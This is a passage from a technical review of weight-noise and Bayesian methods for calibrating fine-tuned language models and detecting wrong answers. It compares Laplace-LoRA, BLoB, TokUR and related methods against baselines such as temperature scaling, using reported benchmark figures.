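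PEP lowered the NLL of every network, though usually not by much. The drop was smallest for VGG19, from 1.176 to 1.165, and largest for DenseNet169, from 1.035 to 0.940. Temperature scaling brought these two down to 1.171 and 1.007. PEP also lowered the error rates by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points, which temperature scaling can't do. The ECE results were mixed. Temperature scaling did better than PEP on three of the networks, and both methods raised the ECE of InceptionV3, which was underconfident to begin with.

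PEP lost its advantage in five experiments on smaller networks, which Mehrtash and colleagues themselves trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs. Temperature scaling gave a lower NLL than PEP in all five. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the NLL was 1.063 for the original network, 0.982 with PEP, 0.956 with temperature scaling and 0.709 for a deep ensemble of ten networks. The deep ensemble also cut the error rate from 33.0% to 22.9%, while PEP left it almost unchanged.

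To study overfitting, Mehrtash and colleagues saved their networks after every epoch, or pass through the training data, and subtracted the training loss from the test loss. The larger this difference, the more PEP helped and the larger the best σ. Likewise, if a language model's adapter has overfitted badly, almost any method that lowers its confidence will produce a large gain, so the size of the gain depends on how long the experimenters trained it.

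### Training-Free Bayesianization step by step

Shi and colleagues convert a finished LoRA adapter BA into a Bayesian adapter without further training. Their method has four steps.

1. Split B with a singular value decomposition, B = U diag(d) Vᵀ. The r columns of U are perpendicular output directions of length 1, the numbers d₁ to dᵣ are the factors by which B stretches its inputs, and V is a rotation.
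2. Regroup the factors into B′ = U diag(d) and A′ = VᵀA. The product B′A′ equals BA, so the adapter works exactly as before.
3. Add noise to A′, with standard deviation σ/dᵢ in row i. Multiplying by B′ stretches that row by dᵢ, so the noise has the same standard deviation σ in each of the r output directions.
4. Search for the largest σ that keeps the loss within a tolerance.

Suppose B has stretching factors of 2 and 0.5, and σ is 0.004. The two rows of A′ get noise of 0.002 and 0.008, so each contributes noise of 0.004 to the full weight matrix. Doubling B and halving A leaves the adapter's behaviour unchanged, but without the correction, the same noise in A would disturb the model twice as much.

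Shi and colleagues search for σ using an "anchor" dataset of 500 training questions, labelled with the adapter's own answers. They start with a range from 0.001 to 0.015. Five times, they test the midpoint and keep the upper or lower half. They use the same σ for every adapter in the model. The table shows an example search with invented losses. The original loss is 0.5000 and the tolerance is 0.3%, so the loss may rise to 0.5015.

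| Step | Range for σ | σ tested | Average loss of the copies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0010 to 0.0150 | 0.0080 | 0.5064 | Too high |
| 2 | 0.0010 to 0.0080 | 0.0045 | 0.5020 | Too high |
| 3 | 0.0010 to 0.0045 | 0.0028 | 0.5008 | Within tolerance |
| 4 | 0.0028 to 0.0045 | 0.0036 | 0.5013 | Within tolerance |
| 5 | 0.0036 to 0.0045 | 0.0041 | 0.5017 | Too high |

The largest σ that passes is 0.0036, and the exact limit lies between that and 0.0041. In the real experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, the search gave ordinary adapters a σ of 0.0038 to 0.0045, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, varying the number of anchor questions from 100 to 2,000 made no clear difference.

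Because the labels are the adapter's own answers, the search gets no information about which answers are wrong.

### The link to variational inference

Shi and colleagues prove that their search is equivalent to a generalised form of variational inference, which chooses σ to minimise

loss(σ) + λ × KL(Q, P)

Here Q is the distribution of the noisy weights, P is the prior and λ sets the weight of the KL penalty. With λ = 1/N, for N training examples, this is ordinary variational inference. If k weights receive noise and the prior has standard deviation σₚ, the penalty is

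KL(Q, P) = (k/2) [ ln(σₚ²/σ²) − 1 + σ²/σₚ² ]

The penalty falls as σ grows towards σₚ, so minimising it under a limit on the loss means taking the largest σ the limit allows, which is what the search does. For every λ, there is a tolerance at which the two problems have the same solution.

The proof assumes that the loss is the NLL and is convex in σ over an interval starting at zero. It also assumes that the prior is a normal distribution wider than this interval and centred on the trained adapter. This centre is an odd choice, because a prior should describe which weights are plausible before training. Since the centre is assumed, the theorem justifies only the choice of the distribution's width.

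The theorem also does not determine the tolerance. In the quadratic approximation, and for σ well below σₚ, the best σ² is λk/tr(H), where the trace covers the k noisy weights, and the loss rises by λk/2. A single rank-8 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 inputs has k = 32,768. For ordinary variational inference with 2,000 training examples, the formula gives a rise in the loss of about 8, far outside the range where the approximation holds. The tolerance of 0.0015 in the worked search corresponds to a λ of about 1 in 11 million, so the noise is as narrow as if the adapter had learned from 11 million examples instead of 2,000. This calculation is rough, but the gap is so large that the 0.3% tolerance has to be judged as a practical rule, by its results.

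### Results on four base models

The test questions came from six public datasets. Two are the small and medium versions of WinoGrande, in which the model picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence. ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions, and BoolQ has yes/no questions about a short text. Shi and colleagues combined the six into one training set of 20,652 questions, trained adapters for two epochs and averaged ten perturbed copies of each. The table gives accuracy and ECE, in percent, before and after adding noise.

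| Base model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 81.4 → 81.3 | 4.5 → 1.2 | 0.43 → 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 86.9 → 86.6 | 4.3 → 1.6 | 0.34 → 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7 → 86.5 | 4.7 → 1.1 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 86.9 → 86.6 | 5.1 → 1.7 | 0.35 → 0.33 |

The ECE fell by about three points or more for every model, while the NLL hardly changed. The earlier formulas predict this for mild overconfidence, since correcting a confidence by a few points changes the likelihood very little. Temperature scaling could also produce this kind of improvement, but Shi and colleagues did not include it among their baselines.

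They also trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on each dataset for five epochs. This made the ordinary adapters more overconfident, with an average ECE of 12.1% and an average NLL of 0.73. Noise reduced these to 9.1% and 0.55. The NLL improved much more than on the combined set, but the adapters were still quite overconfident.

The tolerance rule probably explains part of the remainder. An overfitted adapter has a very small loss on its own training questions, so a tolerance of 0.3% of that loss allows almost no noise. Shi and colleagues recommend a larger tolerance for such adapters. When they instead let the noise change up to 1% of the answers on the anchor questions, the averages fell further, to 6.8% and 0.47. In separate experiments on Llama-2-7B, they set the tolerance at 0.5% or 1%, depending on how overfitted the adapter was, and tried σ values from 0.01 to 0.05. This cut the ECE on the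 small WinoGrande set from 29.8% to 16.3%. The method needs no training, but the user has to choose the tolerance.

Adding noise to the last layer alone gives most of the benefit. On the combined dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, ten samples of last-layer noise gave an ECE of 1.14%, compared with 1.05% for noise in all layers. A hundred samples of last-layer noise gave 0.92%. Drawing that many is practical because the program can compute the earlier layers once and reuse their outputs.

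### Methods that learn the noise

Training-Free Bayesianization uses one σ for the whole model. Other methods use the training data to work out which weights can tolerate more noise, and in which combinations.

*Laplace-LoRA* uses the curvature of the loss around a finished adapter. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, replace the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained adapter weights, with covariance

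Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F is the Fisher information, an estimate of the curvature calculated from gradients, and λ is now the precision (one over the variance) of a prior centred on zero. As in the Laplace approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues, directions with high curvature get little noise. Directions that the data hardly constrain get noise with variance up to that of the prior, 1/λ.

A rank-8 adapter for Llama-2-7B has about 6 million weights, so F would have about 36 trillion entries, too many to work with directly. Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between layers and write each layer's share of F as a product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its gradients. In an adapter, one of these matrices is only 8 by 8, but the other is 4,096 by 4,096, as large as the frozen weight matrix, so they compress it into a low-rank form. A simpler version that kept only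 the diagonal of F, and so treated all weights as independent, did not consistently improve results.

Laplace-LoRA makes predictions using the linear approximation from the mathematical analysis. Under this approximation, the logits follow a normal distribution with covariance JΣJᵀ, so the program samples them directly without building a perturbed model. It must compute the derivatives J for every new question. The method sets λ by estimating how probable the training data are under each value, so it does not need a validation set.

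*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Onal, Flöge and colleagues, 2024) describes SWAG-LoRA, which estimates a normal distribution over the adapter's weights from the path they take during training. The method trains the adapter at a constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving around a good solution instead of settling. It saves the weights at intervals, usually once per epoch, and treats them as samples from the posterior. Their mean becomes the centre of the distribution. Half of the covariance comes from the variance of each individual weight, and the other half from the last K deviations from the mean, which capture how weights move together. The justification is looser than for Laplace-LoRA, because the spread depends on the learning rate as well as on the data.

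*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) learns the noise during fine-tuning. It gives every entry of A a mean and a standard deviation. At each training step, the program draws a noisy A, calculates the loss and updates the means, the standard deviations and B together. A KL penalty keeps the standard deviations from shrinking to zero and pulls the means towards zero. When A is zero the adapter has no effect, so the penalty pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights. In the wide networks of Coker and colleagues, the corresponding penalty pulled the model towards an untrained network.

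B gets no noise because LoRA training starts with B at zero, and random values in both matrices would make the model's outputs fluctuate wildly in the first steps. BLoB also flips the signs of the noise at random for each example in a batch, so the examples don't all share one perturbation and the gradients vary less. Wang and colleagues argue that learning the noise during training is better than adding it afterwards, because a method applied after training can only add noise around the weights already found.

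*ScalaBL* also learns a distribution during fine-tuning, but in far fewer dimensions. For an adapter of rank r, it draws only r random numbers, which the adapter's matrices turn into a change to the full weight matrix. *Variational LoRA with IVON* replaces the usual optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, with IVON. IVON adds noise to the weights at every step and keeps a running estimate of the curvature for each weight. It uses this curvature to set the weight's variance, as in a Laplace approximation that ignores correlations between weights, but the noise also influences which weights training finds.

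The table compares the methods for one rank-8 adapter on a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, which has 65,536 weights of its own.

| Method | Extra numbers stored | Sampled for a prediction | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-Free Bayesianization | 8 noise levels | A′ | None, only the search for σ |
| Laplace-LoRA | Two 8 × 8 matrices and two compressed larger ones | Logits | None, but a pass over the training data to collect gradients |
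| SWAG-LoRA | 65,536 variances and K sets of 65,536 deviations | A and B | Steps at a constant learning rate |
| BLoB | 32,768 standard deviations | A | Noisy fine-tuning in place of ordinary fine-tuning |
| ScalaBL | 8 means and 8 standard deviations | 8 numbers | Noisy fine-tuning in place of ordinary fine-tuning |
| Variational LoRA with IVON | 65,536 curvature estimates | A and B | Fine-tuning with a different optimiser |

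### Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on Llama-2-7B with the same six datasets. In their main comparison, they trained on all available training questions for 5,000 steps of four questions each. That is about 31 passes over the 640 questions in the small WinoGrande set and about two over the 9,427 in BoolQ.

The gains were larger where fine-tuning made more passes over the data. On small WinoGrande, Laplace-LoRA cut the ECE from 31.2% to 2.1% and the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60, with accuracy practically unchanged at 67%. A model that gave both options 50% every time would have an NLL of 0.69, so by this measure the ordinary adapter did much worse than guessing and the corrected one only slightly better. On BoolQ, the NLL fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. Yang and colleagues also report consistent improvements for Mistral-7B and for two smaller, older language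 models, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large.

In a second, fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data as a validation set, stopped training at the best validation accuracy, and used the validation set to fit both a temperature and Laplace-LoRA's prior.

| Dataset | NLL, ordinary | NLL, temperature | NLL, Laplace | ECE, ordinary | ECE, temperature | ECE, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
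| WinoGrande, small | 2.75 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 30.8 | 12.8 | 7.8 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2.43 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 24.9 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 26.1 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 9.8 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Laplace-LoRA had the lowest NLL on all six datasets and beat temperature scaling on ECE on five. But averaged over the datasets, a single temperature achieved 97% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL and 88% of its reduction in ECE. The shape of the noise can explain at most the remaining 3% and 12%, although this small difference favoured Laplace-LoRA in nearly every comparison. Accuracy rose by two points on ARC-Challenge and changed by less than half a point elsewhere.

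Laplace-LoRA does have a practical advantage when data are scarce, because it can use every labelled question for training.

### Separating the noise from the average weights

SWAG-LoRA and BLoB both change the centre of the weight distribution and add noise around it, and either change could cause an improvement. Running each method with only the average weights, without noise, separates the two effects.

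Onal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA (another set of everyday-knowledge questions). They drew 15 samples for each prediction. The table averages their figures over the four datasets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 72.6 | 0.80 |
| Average weights, no noise | 76.1 | 1.21 |
| SWAG-LoRA | 75.5 | 0.78 |
| Ensemble of five ordinary adapters | 72.5 | 0.77 |
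| Ensemble of five SWAG-LoRA runs | 78.1 | 0.63 |

Averaging the weights improved accuracy but made the model much more overconfident. The noise then removed the overconfidence but slightly reduced accuracy. A single SWAG-LoRA run therefore had about the same NLL as ordinary LoRA, and on CommonsenseQA its NLL and ECE were both worse. The clear improvement came from five separate SWAG-LoRA runs, which require five times as much fine-tuning. An ensemble of five ordinary LoRA adapters helped little, perhaps because adapters that share a frozen base model disagree less than separately trained networks.

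The baselines in these papers differ so much that their gains are hard to compare. For ordinary LoRA on Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues reported an accuracy of 66.3% and an NLL of 3.28 on ARC-Challenge in their main comparison, while Onal and colleagues reported 57.8% and 1.14. Onal and colleagues took their Laplace-LoRA figures from the paper by Yang and colleagues, so part of any difference between their method and Laplace-LoRA comes from how each team trained its adapters.

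Shi and colleagues, several of whom also developed BLoB, compared it with other methods on Llama-3.1-8B and trained all the adapters themselves. BLoB and Training-Free Bayesianization each used ten samples. The reported results are averages over the six separate datasets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 85.1 | 12.1 | 0.73 |
| BLoB's means, no noise | 85.6 | 9.1 | 0.49 |
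| BLoB | 84.9 | 4.6 | 0.39 |
| BLoB's means with training-free noise | 85.8 | 4.4 | 0.39 |
| Ensemble of three ordinary adapters | 85.8 | 10.2 | 0.56 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 84.5 | 5.5 | 0.78 |

Using only the means of BLoB's weights gave about 70% of its improvement in NLL. These means form a single ordinary adapter, which needs only one run per question. This result fits the older use of weight noise as a regulariser, since training with noise reduced the adapter's overfitting. Averaging the predictions of ten noisy copies then halved the ECE. Shi and colleagues did not try temperature scaling on BLoB's means, so it is unclear how much of this reduction in ECE requires an ensemble.

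Replacing BLoB's learned standard deviations with a single tuned σ gave equally good results. How the noise was distributed over the weights also mattered little in other tests. Starting from BLoB's means, Shi and colleagues compared their scaled noise with full-rank noise and with noise of one fixed size in A. Scaled noise had the best average rank for accuracy and ECE, and fixed-size noise had the best for NLL. On small WinoGrande, where the differences were relatively large, the ECE was 8.2% with scaled noise, 10.4% with full-rank noise and 9.2% with fixed-size noise, compared with 15.4% for the means alone. These results suggest that training with noise finds better weights, but they don't support the claim of Wang and colleagues that the noise has to be learned along with the weights.

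Laplace-LoRA had a higher average NLL than ordinary LoRA in this comparison because of two datasets, ARC-Easy and OpenBookQA. Its NLL was lower on the other four. On ARC-Easy, its NLL was 1.04, against 0.46 for ordinary LoRA, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that Laplace-LoRA reduced NLL from 1.26 to 0.49 on Llama-2-7B. The cause of this discrepancy is uncertain because the base model, training and software all differed. Teams may also tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, which makes independent benchmarks such as *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) useful.

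### What multiple-choice tests can show

Multiple-choice questions suit calibration research because each has one correct answer and the model's probability for each option comes from the logits of a single token. The experiments above give good evidence that fine-tuning on small datasets makes 7- and 8-billion-weight models overconfident, and that several kinds of noise reduce the overconfidence without much loss of accuracy.

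These experiments are less suited to ranking the methods. The ARC-Challenge test set that Shi and colleagues used has 299 questions. At an accuracy of 82%, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 2.2 points, which is larger than most of the differences in accuracy between methods. Testing two methods on the same questions cancels part of this error. But the uncertainties in these papers come from repeated training runs scored on the same questions, so they don't include the error from the choice of questions. The small number of questions affects ECE even more. If 20 answers fall into a group with a confidence of 0.80, chance produces an average gap of about 7 points between accuracy and confidence, even for a perfectly calibrated model.

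The experiments also can't show whether the benefit shrinks as models grow. All the main results are for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, released in 2023 and 2024. Shi and colleagues considered a Llama model with 1 billion weights but discarded its results because it adapted poorly to the tasks. Yang and colleagues tested the much smaller RoBERTa models, but on different tasks, so those results don't provide a comparison by size either.

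Finally, a good result for an adapter trained on one narrow task may not carry over to a general assistant. Yang and colleagues chose fine-tuning partly because large pretrained models were already reasonably well calibrated, which left less room for improvement. An assistant also writes long answers, where many different wordings can be correct and an early mistake affects everything after it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs testing on such tasks.

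## Experiments on generated text: using noise to find wrong answers

A model writing out a solution to a mathematics problem produces several hundred tokens, each with its own probabilities, but the reader mainly wants to know whether the final number is right. To estimate this with weight noise, researchers have either had the unperturbed model write the answer and perturbed copies score it, or had perturbed copies write the answers and a program compare them.

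### Why long answers are harder

Uncertainty about a whole answer is the entropy of the distribution over every text the model could write. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token answers, too many to sum over. The chain rule of entropy splits the uncertainty of a text into a sum over its tokens, each given the text before it, and a program can instead compute such a sum along the one answer the model wrote.

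The sum of the token uncertainties grows with the length of the answer. At an average of 0.1 bits per token, a 400-token answer scores 40 bits and a 200-token answer scores 20. Dividing by length removes this effect, but then one uncertain number among 300 predictable tokens hardly changes the score. The sum also counts uncertainty about wording. If a model gives "So" and "Therefore" a 50% probability each at the start of a sentence, that adds one bit, although the choice doesn't affect the answer.

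### TokUR: scoring one answer with perturbed copies

TokUR, the method of Zhang and colleagues, perturbs the query and key matrices, the attention weights that determine which earlier positions a token draws on. A singular value decomposition of such a matrix W₀ gives its output directions, as it did for B in Training-Free Bayesianization. TokUR takes the eight with the largest stretching factors as the columns of a matrix U′ and adds noise only along these:

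W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

The entries of ε are independent normal variables with σ = 0.1, about 25 times the σ that Shi and colleagues' search chose for ordinary adapters on Llama-3.1-8B. Noise in the query and key weights has to pass through a softmax, which may be why the model tolerates so much of it. The measured uncertainty rose sharply above a σ of about 0.2, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the copies had moved too far from the trained model.

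The scoring has four steps.

1. The unperturbed model writes an answer.
2. At each position in that text, two perturbed copies compute probabilities for the next token. The noise is fresh at every position.
3. The entropy identity splits each token's total uncertainty into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.
4. The program adds up each of the three quantities over the whole answer.

Suppose the next token can only be "4" or "6", and the two copies give "4" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The average probability is 0.75, which gives an entropy of 0.811 bits. This is the total uncertainty. The copies' entropies are 0.469 and 0.971 bits, and their average, 0.720 bits, is the aleatoric part. The difference between the total and the aleatoric part, 0.091 bits, is the epistemic part.

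Two copies give only a rough estimate of the epistemic part. For small noise, the estimate averages half the true value, because two draws vary less around their own mean than around the true mean. This constant factor doesn't change how answers rank, but the random error in each estimate can.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the summed score is unbiased, meaning that its average over many answers to one question equals the model's uncertainty about the whole answer. The proof assumes that answers are drawn from the averaged prediction of the perturbed copies. TokUR draws them from the unperturbed model, so the result holds only approximately. The theorem also concerns the uncertainty of the question, so it doesn't imply that a higher-scoring answer is more likely to be wrong.

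In one example, the 1-billion-weight Llama model had to find the difference between two workers' pay, $9,600 and $7,200. It subtracted the larger number from the smaller, and its uncertainty was high both at that step and at the minus sign in its final answer.

### How much of TokUR's score is length

The main tests used 1,300 school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH500 and 5,000 harder ones from DeepScaleR. On MATH500 with Llama-3.2-1B, TokUR's total uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.554 for the log-probability of the answer. These two scores are not directly comparable, because the log-probability was averaged over tokens while TokUR's score was summed. Zhang and colleagues also calculated each score as a sum and as a per-token average, and added a score based only on the answer's length. The table gives AUROC for the same model.

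| Score | MATH500, average | MATH500, sum | GSM8K, average | GSM8K, sum | DeepScaleR, average | DeepScaleR, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.554 | 0.794 | 0.690 | 0.737 | 0.538 | 0.826 |
| Entropy, no noise | 0.571 | – | 0.712 | – | 0.561 | – |
| TokUR, total | 0.571 | 0.806 | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| TokUR, epistemic | 0.616 | 0.797 | 0.660 | 0.718 | 0.621 | 0.829 |
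| Length alone | – | 0.763 | – | 0.657 | – | 0.787 |

Summing instead of averaging accounts for nearly all of the apparent advantage. Long answers are more often wrong, probably because hard problems need more steps, and a summed score reflects answer length. When both scores are summed, TokUR's total beats log-probability by 0.009 to 0.014 here and by 0.008 to 0.011 with Llama-3.1-8B. With only 500 questions in MATH500, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, although comparing methods on the same questions cancels part of that error.

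Even this small gain may not come from the noise. When both are averaged over tokens, the entropy of the unperturbed model and TokUR's total uncertainty have almost the same AUROC on all three datasets. Adding noise therefore had no measurable effect on the total, and the gain over log-probability may reflect the difference between entropy and log-probability. Comparing against the summed entropy of the unperturbed model would settle this, but the experiments did not include that baseline.

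TokUR's epistemic score exists only when there is noise. Averaged over tokens, it did better than noise-free entropy on MATH500 and DeepScaleR but worse on GSM8K. Summed over tokens, it was the best of TokUR's three scores in only one of twelve comparisons across two Llama and two Qwen models. Two recent noise-free scores also did better when averaged. DeepConf, which averages the log-probabilities of the leading candidates for each token, reached 0.718 on MATH500 and 0.757 on GSM8K. The GSM8K result is higher than any of TokUR's scores.

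In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues partly controlled for difficulty by sorting 5,500 problems into eleven levels, based on how often another model failed on them in ten attempts. The AUROC within each level stayed above 0.5 but tended to fall as the problems became harder, so TokUR separated right answers from wrong ones least well on problems where errors are common.

Outside mathematics, TokUR also did well on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. With Qwen2.5-3B, its total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.714, while the four noise-free baselines scored between 0.42 and 0.48. On programming problems, it had no advantage (0.632, against 0.636 for DeepConf). These comparisons don't separate the effect of noise from the effect of summing.

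### Choosing among sampled answers

The epistemic part was more useful for selecting answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 answers to each problem at a temperature of 0.8. They took N of these, kept the 10% with the best scores, and chose the most common final answer among them. They averaged all scores over tokens here so that length could not dominate. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, in percent.

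| Model | N | Log-probability | TokUR, total | TokUR, epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 26.4 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 64 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 38.6 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 50.9 | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 256 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 65.3 |

Selecting answers by epistemic uncertainty did 0.8 to 2.2 points better than selecting by log-probability, while selecting by total uncertainty gained less or nothing. This suggests that disagreement between copies of the model provides some information that the model's probabilities don't. But the comparison leaves out a majority vote over all N answers. With N = 16, keeping 10% leaves one or two answers, so a vote among all 16 might well do better than selecting by any of the scores.

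### Letting the noise change the answer

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) used perturbed copies of a model to generate text, aiming to detect hallucinations, meaning plausible but incorrect answers. A later version with the same title (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

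For each new answer, the program draws one list of random numbers between 0 and α and adds it, at every token, to the output of the feed-forward block in roughly the top third of the layers. It then samples the answer as usual, at a temperature of 0.5. After ten answers, it extracts the final result from each and computes the entropy of these results. If seven answers end in 12 and three in 15, the entropy is 0.88 bits, even if the reasoning is worded differently in all ten. This "answer entropy" avoids the wording problem, at least for questions with short final answers.

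Random numbers between 0 and α average α/2, so all the copies shift in the same average direction as well as differing from one another. Liu and colleagues describe their distribution as centred on the trained weights, which isn't quite right. Testing the constant shift alone would show how much of the gain comes from randomness.

### When activation noise is equivalent to weight noise

Adding a fixed list of numbers to a layer's output has the same effect as changing the layer's biases, the constants that a layer adds whatever its input. Since biases are parameters, each draw does produce a slightly different model. Liu and colleagues also argue that changing the ordinary weights would have a similar effect. If the same random number ε is added to every weight θⱼ leading into a unit with inputs hⱼ and bias γ, then

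Σⱼ (θⱼ + ε)hⱼ + γ = Σⱼ θⱼhⱼ + (γ + ε Σⱼ hⱼ)

As long as the inputs have about the same sum for every token, this is a change in the bias.

The argument depends on using one ε for all the weights of a unit. For example, the inputs of two tokens, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), both sum to 6, so shared noise shifts the unit by 6ε in each case. Independent noise shifts it by ε₁ + 2ε₂ + 3ε₃ for the first token and by 3ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃ for the second, and the two shifts can have opposite signs. Unlike bias noise, which only moves a unit's baseline, the independent noise in the basic recipe can therefore change how the unit distinguishes between inputs.

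### Detection scores with and without noise

Liu and colleagues tested five models on GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-form answers. The baseline was ordinary sampling, also with ten answers at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives AUROC without and with noise.

| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
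| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.781 → 0.813 | 0.730 → 0.750 | 0.776 → 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The mean AUROC rose in all fifteen cases, though by a negligible amount for Phi-3-mini on TriviaQA. The average gain was about 0.044 on GSM8K, 0.018 on CommonsenseQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect of noise accumulates over the written reasoning steps in GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, whereas TriviaQA answers are only a few words long. The larger of the two Llama-2 models gained less on GSM8K and more on the other two datasets, so size had no consistent effect.

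The comparison slightly favours the noise, because Liu and colleagues tuned α on validation data for each model and dataset but kept the temperature fixed. They also tested other temperatures for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K. Without noise, the AUROC was 0.661 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.716 at 0.5, 0.724 at 0.8 and 0.723 at 1.0. With noise, at a temperature of 0.8, the AUROC was between 0.772 and 0.790 for every noise level they tried. Raising the temperature as far as 1.0 therefore did not reproduce the gain.

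At a temperature of 0.8, the smallest noise (α = 0.01) already gave most of the improvement, which is hard to explain because nine times as much noise should make the copies disagree far more. At a temperature of 0.5, the AUROC fell from 0.757 at α = 0.01 to 0.727 at α = 0.03, then rose to 0.761 at α = 0.07. Differences of 0.03 between individual settings may therefore be mostly chance, and the consistent direction of the effect across models is more convincing than any one figure.

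Liu and colleagues offer a second argument that noise and sampling are complementary. They computed answer entropy once with sampling but no noise, and once with noise but no sampling, so that each copy always chose its most probable token. The two entropies had a correlation of 0.58 across the GSM8K questions. But ten answers give only a rough estimate of entropy, so the entropies from two separate runs of ordinary sampling wouldn't correlate perfectly either. Without that second correlation for comparison, 0.58 is weak evidence that the two methods measure different things.

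The choice of score can matter more than the noise. With Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, predictive entropy, which uses the probabilities of the sampled texts, had an AUROC of 0.793 without noise and 0.799 with it. Answer entropy reached only 0.751 with noise. Someone with access to the model's probabilities would gain about five times as much by switching from answer entropy to predictive entropy as by adding noise.

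### One draw per answer

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Many Minds from One Model*, place the noise in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers for each token to a standard size. Their method, B-Trans, adds a random offset to the output of each of these layers:

output = Norm(x) + z

The entries of z are normally distributed. As in the method of Liu and colleagues, adding z is equivalent to changing biases, and the program draws z once and keeps it for the whole answer. The offsets take up less than a megabyte.

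To test whether keeping the noise fixed matters, Yang and Zhang compared it with fresh noise at every token, using the same σ of 0.02. Qwen3-1.7B solved 46.4% of MATH500 problems with fixed noise and 40.2% with fresh noise. Consecutive solution steps were also less similar in meaning with fresh noise. TokUR's fresh noise does not harm the solutions in this way because its perturbed copies are not used to generate text. Zhang and colleagues found that fresh noise gave better scores for selecting answers than one draw per answer.

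B-Trans is designed to produce varied answers rather than to detect errors. Yang and Zhang tested it with two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They counted a question as solved if any of K answers was correct. B-Trans matched high-temperature sampling at K = 1 and increasingly outperformed it as K grew. Varied answers can raise this score even when they are guesses, since ten random guesses on a ten-option question include the right answer 65% of the time. The result doesn't show whether a user who doesn't know the right answer could use disagreement among the answers to detect errors.

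Yang and Zhang also used B-Trans to generate practice answers for reinforcement learning, in groups of 16 per problem. The training method compares answers within a group, so the model learns little when they are all alike. Average accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems was higher than after training on ordinary samples: 55.7% versus 51.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, 64.9% versus 63.7% for Qwen3-8B, and 37.4% versus 34.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. They give no error bars for these figures. The experiment measured the benefit of training on varied answers, not whether noise can identify wrong ones.

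### Choosing the answer that agrees with the others

Translations and summaries have no short final result to count. Minimum Bayes risk decoding handles them with a measure of similarity. A model writes several candidates, and a program picks the one most similar to the rest:

score(y) = Σ u(y, y′)

The sum runs over the other candidates y′, and u measures the similarity between two texts. If candidates A and B have a similarity of 0.9, A and C 0.5, and B and C 0.6, then A scores 1.4, B 1.5 and C 1.1, so the program returns B.

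In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) took the candidates from several sets of weights instead of one. They trained with the IVON optimiser and drew four sets of weights from the posterior it learned. They also tried deep ensembles of four models. The table shows BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations (higher is better). Within each row, all methods made the same number of similarity comparisons.

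| Model and task | One set of weights | Four draws from one posterior | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned, English to German | 19.7 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
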